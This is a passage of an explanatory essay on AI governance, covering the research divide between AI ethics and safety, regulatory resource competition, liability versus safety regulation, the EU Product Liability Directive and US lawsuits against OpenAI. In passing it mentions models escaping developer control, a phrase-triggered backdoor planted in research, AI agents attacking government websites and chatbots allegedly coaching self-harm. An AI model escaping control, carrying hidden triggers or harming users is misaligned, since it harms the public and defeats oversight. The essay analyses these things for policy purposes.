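Crowding out might be more likely among specialists, who compete for grants and influence. AI ethics researchers have mostly studied discrimination and other harm to people, while AI safety researchers have concentrated on how capable models might fail or escape control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 1,775 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers.

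The researchers used a language model to score how far each ethics or safety paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and they checked 272 of its classifications themselves. Of the papers whose full text they could obtain, 95.4% did not engage seriously with the other field. Of the rest, 72 mentioned the other field's concerns without dealing with the disagreements, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers).

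Open conflict is therefore rare in published research, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their collection excludes social media and influential online forums. The 95.4% figure may also make the fields seem more hostile than they are. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring method also counts papers that merely have a narrow subject. A researcher who improves a test for biased lending has little reason to discuss whether AI might escape human control.

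The two fields also share several problems, including opacity. Ethics researchers have studied explanations that are missing or that give people nothing to act on, and safety researchers have examined models' internal workings to monitor and control them. Progress on one problem could help with the other, but few researchers combine the two. None of the 59 connecting papers addressed robustness against attacks, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

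Some safeguards do conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that it is harder to make a model both robust and private than to achieve either alone. More money would not remove these trade-offs, so developers would still have to decide how much of one protection to give up for the other.

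Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce attention and funding, but they did not measure funding. Their results show how researchers write about each other, not whether a grant for one field means less money for the other.

### Time, money and staff

People can become more worried about two problems at once, and participants in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could give every kind of harm a high score because they rated each one separately. Officials, however, have to divide their time between problems, because a legislature has a limited number of days for debate and a regulator has a fixed number of staff in any one year.

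Over a longer period, however, the total can grow. Suppose a regulator has 80 people working on discrimination and 20 on advanced models. If it responds to alarm about advanced models by splitting its staff equally between the two, the discrimination team loses 30 people. But if legislators respond to the same alarm by doubling the staff to 200, an equal split gives the discrimination team 100 people, 20 more than before, even though its share of the staff falls from 80% to 50%.

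TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* says that policymakers often give security and misuse immediate attention but treat fairness and transparency as less urgent. Counts of US federal documents partly support this, since far more mention security weaknesses than discrimination. But this difference does not show that one subject took time from the other, since Congress might not have passed more laws against discrimination even if nobody had ever mentioned cyberattacks.

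The EU's Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. This is also ambiguous evidence of crowding out. A shortage of experts may have contributed to the delay, but that would be crowding out only if work on general-purpose models had occupied the people who could have written the missing technical standards.

Competition for staff seems most likely where the same organisations have to deal with all the risks. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues assigned most of the responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. This could overload both, but it also means that one measure can serve several purposes. For example, the compulsory incident reports that Hoffmann recommends could cover both a biased hiring system and a model that escaped its developer's control.

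### Measuring hidden harm and lost resources

Regulators could estimate how much harm the incident records miss by checking decisions at random. Suppose an agency's software leads to 500,000 refusals a year, and independent reviewers find mistakes in 4% of a random sample of 2,000 of them. The agency is making about 20,000 wrongful refusals a year. If the press has reported only five of them, incident counts are a very poor guide to this kind of harm. Researchers could also better test whether more capable systems do more harm if compulsory reports identified the model and how widely people used it.

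A better experiment on crowding out would have participants read the same headlines, then divide $100 million among investigating discrimination, testing advanced models and other public services. If those who read about extinction took money from discrimination work, the critics would have a stronger case. If they took it from other public services, or asked for a larger budget, the two concerns would seem more complementary. Legislative staff and regulators would be more informative participants than the general public.

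The most direct evidence would come from budgets and timesheets. Researchers could compare California, New York and Illinois, which have frontier AI laws, with similar states that don't. They could measure the money and staff hours spent on civil rights enforcement, and the number of discrimination cases completed, for several years before and after each law. If these fell in the three states but not in the others, that would suggest crowding out. With only three states, a change of governor or a recession could produce the same pattern, so researchers would also need to ask officials what work they had put aside.

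## Whether the law should act before or after harm

A court can order a lender to compensate people its software rejected because of their race. It can do much less for the victims of a disaster that kills thousands and bankrupts the company responsible. Lawyers distinguish ex ante rules, which impose duties before any harm happens, from ex post remedies, such as compensation or penalties, which follow it. Courts can judge harmful outputs afterwards, but rules about opacity and robustness mostly have to apply beforehand, so people who disagree about which risks to put first often also disagree about when the law should act.

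Whether a policy puts harmful outputs or technical risks first doesn't fully determine whether it acts before or after harm. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cares most about rights but wants public bodies to obtain approval before they use a system. A developer's failure to test its model can also become the basis of a lawsuit after someone gets hurt.

### Shavell's four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits with safety regulation as ways to control the risk of accidents. It identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether the company might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

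Liability has an advantage when companies understand a risk better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Officials who know less may demand too much or too little. But liability gives a company less reason to be careful if it could not pay in full or if its victims might never sue. Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts act only when someone sues, while inspectors also have to check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

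These factors give different answers for a biased lending system and for a rare catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

| Factor | Biased lending software | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The lender has the records, which favours liability | The developer knows its model and the government may know more about attackers, so neither approach has a clear advantage |
| Ability to pay | A bank can usually pay, which favours liability | Few companies could pay in full, which favours regulation |
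| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | High, because applicants rarely learn of the bias, which favours regulation | Hard to judge, because investigators would try hard but might not trace the cause |
| Running costs | Many small lawsuits are expensive, which favours regulation unless victims can sue together | Supervision costs money every year, which favours liability, but there are few developers to supervise |

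Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 1,000 people, who each lose $2,000. The total harm is $2 million, but if only 1% of them sue and win, the lender pays $20,000. An audit that cost $200,000 and prevented all the harm would save society ten times its price, but the lender would lose $180,000 by paying for it.

Stronger remedies after the harm can still work here. A state attorney general could sue on behalf of all 1,000 people, or a court could multiply the damages to account for victims who never came forward. Either could raise what the lender owes back to about $2 million, which a bank can afford.

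Shavell concluded that societies had broadly chosen well in leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment. An AI catastrophe would clearly belong with the major hazards. Biased lending is harder to place because its victims suffer losses like those from ordinary accidents but have more difficulty discovering who hurt them.

### A developer that cannot pay

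Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and its developer has $10 billion in assets. The expected loss to society is $100 million, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns:

society's expected loss = 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

developer's expected loss = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. If victims also had only a 50% chance of proving their case, the developer's expected loss would fall to $5 million. Higher damages would not help, because the developer would have no money left to pay them. Its managers might still take the precaution out of conscience or to protect the company's reputation, but the threat of lawsuits would be only a small part of their incentive.

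A regulator can avoid this problem by fining developers for skipping the precaution instead of for causing a disaster. If the regulator had a 90% chance of catching a developer that skipped it, and could fine that developer $100 million, the expected fine would be $90 million. Complying would cost less than that, and the developer could afford the fine.

But the regulator has to know which precaution to require. If ten developers each had to spend $50 million and only one of them had a dangerous model, they would spend $500 million to prevent an expected loss of $100 million. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, because regulators lack perfect information and companies may escape paying for the harm they cause, and that using both is generally best. In the AI example, a regulator could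 require a few precautions of every developer, and the threat of lawsuits would give those with riskier models a reason to go further.

The law could also require insurance. If the developer had to carry $50 billion of coverage on top of its own assets, a fair premium for this level of annual risk would be $50 million a year, which would raise its total expected cost to $60 million. That would justify the $50 million precaution, provided the insurer lowered the premium for developers that took it. An insurer that could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one might charge the same premium for both or refuse to cover either.

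A company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes even when that harm falls far short of a catastrophe. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, unofficially counted around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI as of October, in addition to 29 over copyright. The blog argued that any lawyer would have to consider bankruptcy, and pointed to the Johnson & Johnson unit that filed for bankruptcy over claims about baby powder. The concern is speculative because no court had awarded damages in these cases, but victims who win against an insolvent company may recover little.

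### Proving what went wrong

To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Both are harder to prove when an AI system is opaque. Rane notes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. The cause may be some combination of the training data, the model's design, the goal developers set for it and the safety checks they left out. Several companies may be involved, and each can blame another.

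Statistics can sometimes take the place of an explanation. In many civil cases, a claimant has to show that her account is more likely than not. In the benefits example, the detector wrongly flagged 343 honest people in group B, and 196 of those flags came from the gap between the groups. There is therefore a 57% chance that the gap explains any one person's flag, if nothing else is known about her. The general formula is:

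share of flags due to the gap = 1 − (1 ÷ ratio of the two false-positive rates)

The share passes 50% only when the ratio is above two. In the Swedish audit, the ratio was 2.4 for people of foreign background, a share of 58%, and about 1.7 for women, a share of 41%. On this evidence alone, anyone of foreign background who was wrongly flagged could argue that bias was the probable cause, but a wrongly flagged woman could not, even though the system had treated women unfairly too. Courts may also be reluctant to decide one person's case from group averages. An authority can avoid both problems by suing over the whole pattern of wrongful flags.

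### What a developer should have foreseen

Negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Rane argues that ordinary users cannot be expected to foresee harmful AI behaviour, because it differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers could foresee more of it by testing, but they have little incentive to do so. Testing costs money, and if it reveals a danger, a victim's lawyer may later use the results to show that the company knew about it.

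Companies may also blame the user. In a case Rane describes, Tesla argued that a driver using its Autopilot software should have been paying attention and prevented a fatal crash, but the jury was not persuaded.

A woman sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

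Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. A developer could easily predict that a chatbot with an enormous number of users would sometimes talk to people planning violence, but it would have been very hard to predict that ChatGPT would talk to this man before this attack. The broad description makes nearly every harm foreseeable, so developers would be liable for almost anything. The narrow one would excuse them whenever a model did something new, which would reward them for building unpredictable systems.

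Rane proposes that courts start by presuming that AI is less predictable than people are. A developer could counter this presumption by publishing thorough studies of its model's behaviour, having independent testers try it on realistic uses, and releasing data that outsiders could check. Courts would then ask what the developer knew and what it should have known. Although this remedy applies after harm, it would encourage developers to test their models beforehand. The tests could still miss a fault like the one Betley and colleagues planted, which appeared only when a request contained a particular phrase. A court would then have to decide whether a careful developer should be liable for it.

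### The revised Product Liability Directive

European product liability law avoids some of these questions because victims do not have to prove that a company was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if the company was not at fault, but that this no-fault liability does not cover money the agent loses.

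If an AI system for managing diabetes recommends a dangerous overdose of insulin, the patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect injured him. He could hardly prove either by examining a neural network. The directive makes his case easier by specifying when courts should presume the defect or its link to the injury.

Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which a court presumes a product is defective: the company refused to disclose relevant evidence, the company broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

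The most important change for opaque systems applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If the patient shows that a defect is likely, or that it likely caused his injury, the court must presume the point he cannot prove. DataGuidance notes that he does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty. This shifts more of the burden of proof to the company, which can still try to rebut the presumption.

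The presumption about safety rules connects the two kinds of law. If the insulin software broke the AI Act's duties on accuracy or robustness, the patient could use the breach as evidence of a defect. Until those postponed duties take effect, he would have to rely on breaches of other safety rules. Postponing a rule meant to prevent harm can therefore also weaken the remedies available after harm occurs.

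The directive mainly covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give anyone a claim, so a woman rejected for a job by biased software would get nothing under it. The directive also compensates people, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI, whose research prototype was in any case not on the market.

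### What Europe lost with the AI Liability Directive

A second law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, would have helped the rejected job applicant by making it easier to bring claims under national laws that require proof of fault, including discrimination claims where national law allowed them. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, after concluding that agreement was unlikely.

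Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the employer or the developer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that the applicant suspected had harmed her. If she then proved that one of them had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that this breach led to the system's output. She would still have had to prove that the output was the reason she did not get the job.

EU equality law limits what job applicants lost when the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, because it already makes an employer justify its decision once an applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. But applicants need records to find those facts, and the directive would have given them a way to get those records. The loss may be greater for those with other complaints, such as a business that loses money because of someone else's AI agent.

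Europeans disagree about whether the EU needs further legislation on harm from AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says several members of the European Parliament are concerned that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them, but these fines do not compensate victims.

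Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the Parliament's centrist parties were divided over the issue. A Green member argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. Supporters of new rules would do better to cite software that quietly refuses people jobs, because the revised Product Liability Directive already covers exploding chargers.

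### How far general law reaches in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI liability, so states and campaign groups have used older, general laws. In their 2026 lawsuits against AI companies, they asked for much more than compensation.

| Who sued | Main legal arguments | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, in June | Deceptive practices, public nuisance, breach of a duty of care | An end to claims that ChatGPT is safe, protection of children's data and, since September, outside oversight of new models |
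| Eight other states, in October | Consumer protection laws | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages and limits on self-improving models |
| Four nonprofits, in November | Unfair competition and public nuisance | A halt to the development of the most advanced models |

Florida's case shows how much a consumer protection law can cover. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the American privacy group EPIC sees the case as confirmation that no law exempts AI. Eight more states sued on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. They also say these risks were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving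 them.

A claim of deception avoids some of the difficulties that opacity creates. A family trying to prove that ChatGPT caused a suicide may have to reconstruct months of conversation and rule out other causes, while a state trying to prove deception can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what the company's own tests showed. The same approach would work against a company that called an unpredictable system reliable, but not against one that admitted its system was dangerous and sold it anyway.

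The states also want courts to prevent future harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that some of them are seeking to restrict self-improving models unless someone shows that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, a law normally used to punish false advertising would work much like a licensing system. But consumer protection law contains no test of alignment, so a judge would have to invent one or adopt one from expert witnesses who disagree.

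The nonprofits are asking for even more. They want a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Several of these concern what a model is or could do, so the plaintiffs are using a law about business conduct to challenge models' intrinsic properties.

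Unlike a regulator, private plaintiffs can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The catastrophe the nonprofits fear has not happened, but they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. Past incidents, such as AI agents attacking government websites, let them cite some actual harm, but a court could respond to those incidents with an order that covers containment and does not restrict development.

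Litigation is also slow and uneven. A federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026), and the state's request for outside oversight was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Even a successful case binds only the companies involved. When Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, its new safety measures did not apply to its competitors, and Meta urged them to adopt similar ones.

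Lawsuits can affect companies before a judge rules. After Florida asked for oversight, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to this, though OpenAI was also dealing with the consequences of the attack on Hugging Face. General law can also discourage companies from slowing down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit accusing four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow development. A company could be sued both for continuing to build advanced models and for slowing down with its rivals, which is a reason for legislators to specify which they want companies to do.

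### Acting too early and acting too late

In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposes a federal law that relies on courts to deal with harm after it happens. He argues that the common law, which judges develop case by case, already applies to AI and will probably serve well for at least the next few years. His proposal would bar states for three years from passing new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. Ball worries that legislators will regulate too soon or target the wrong things, and limit a vital technology while nobody agrees on what the rules should achieve.

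Even Ball does not want to rely entirely on remedies after harm. Under his proposal, the largest developers would have to disclose how they assess and reduce serious risks, and developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend those models to behave. These light duties would apply before any harm occurred. They would also help courts, because a victim could compare a company's published intentions with what its model did.

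The cost of acting early depends on whether legislators can correct a mistake. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year, and the risk it addresses has a 50% chance of being real. The rule prevents $500 million of harm a year if the risk is real and nothing if it isn't. Legislators will find out in two years whether the risk is real.

| Policy | Expected net benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pass the rule now and keep it | $1.5 billion |
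| Wait two years, then pass it only if the risk is real | $1.6 billion |
| Pass it now, then repeal it after two years if the risk is not real | $1.9 billion |

Waiting is slightly better than passing a rule that nobody will ever repeal, but a rule with an expiry date is better than both. This ranking would change if there were only a 10% chance that the risk was real. The rule would then lose an expected $50 million a year until legislators learned the truth, and waiting would be best.

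This supports Ball's caution about permanent rules on uncertain risks, but not necessarily a ban on state laws in the meantime. States that tried different rules could produce some of the evidence he wants. But companies would have to comply with conflicting requirements, and some would spend money on compliance that they could not recover if the rules were repealed.

The calculation also assumes that a society can absorb two years of harm. It often can when the harm comes from task-specific systems. A lender, for example, can reverse a refusal and pay compensation, though a family that loses its home may never fully recover. But a society cannot absorb a catastrophe, or the harm from a dangerous model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. After harm of this kind, it may be unable to repeal a mistaken rule, so the case for acting early is much stronger, even when the odds are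 uncertain.

### Measuring what liability achieves

Researchers could measure how often organisations avoid paying for ordinary harms. In the earlier example of an agency that made about 20,000 wrongful refusals a year, they could check how many of the people refused had won a correction or compensation. If half had, remedies after harm would be working fairly well. If only 1% had, legislators would need to make claims easier or require the agency to check its decisions in advance.

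Researchers could use the revised Product Liability Directive to test whether companies are more careful when injured people can claim compensation more easily. They could compare countries that have adopted the new rules with member states that miss the December deadline, checking whether AI products cause fewer injuries and whether companies do more testing before release where the rules apply. The effect may be hard to detect because many companies sell the same product across Europe, so products designed for a single country would be more informative.

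Insurers' quotes would be useful evidence of whether liability is enough to prevent catastrophes. A government could ask several insurers to quote for $50 billion of cover, with and without an independent audit of the developer's models. Large discounts for audited developers would suggest that insurers can recognise good precautions and that liability could encourage developers to take them. If no insurer would offer the cover at a reasonable price, it would be hard to argue that the threat of lawsuits was enough.

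The cases against OpenAI may also produce evidence of whether the harms were foreseeable, because each side can demand the other's documents. If the company's records show that staff predicted the harms and managers overruled them, negligence law can deal with similar cases once victims get access to such records. If staff looked carefully and still did not foresee the harms, a rule requiring them to assess specific risks would probably not have helped either. Legislators would then have more reason to require precautions that work against unexpected behaviour, such as strict containment during tests and gradual release.
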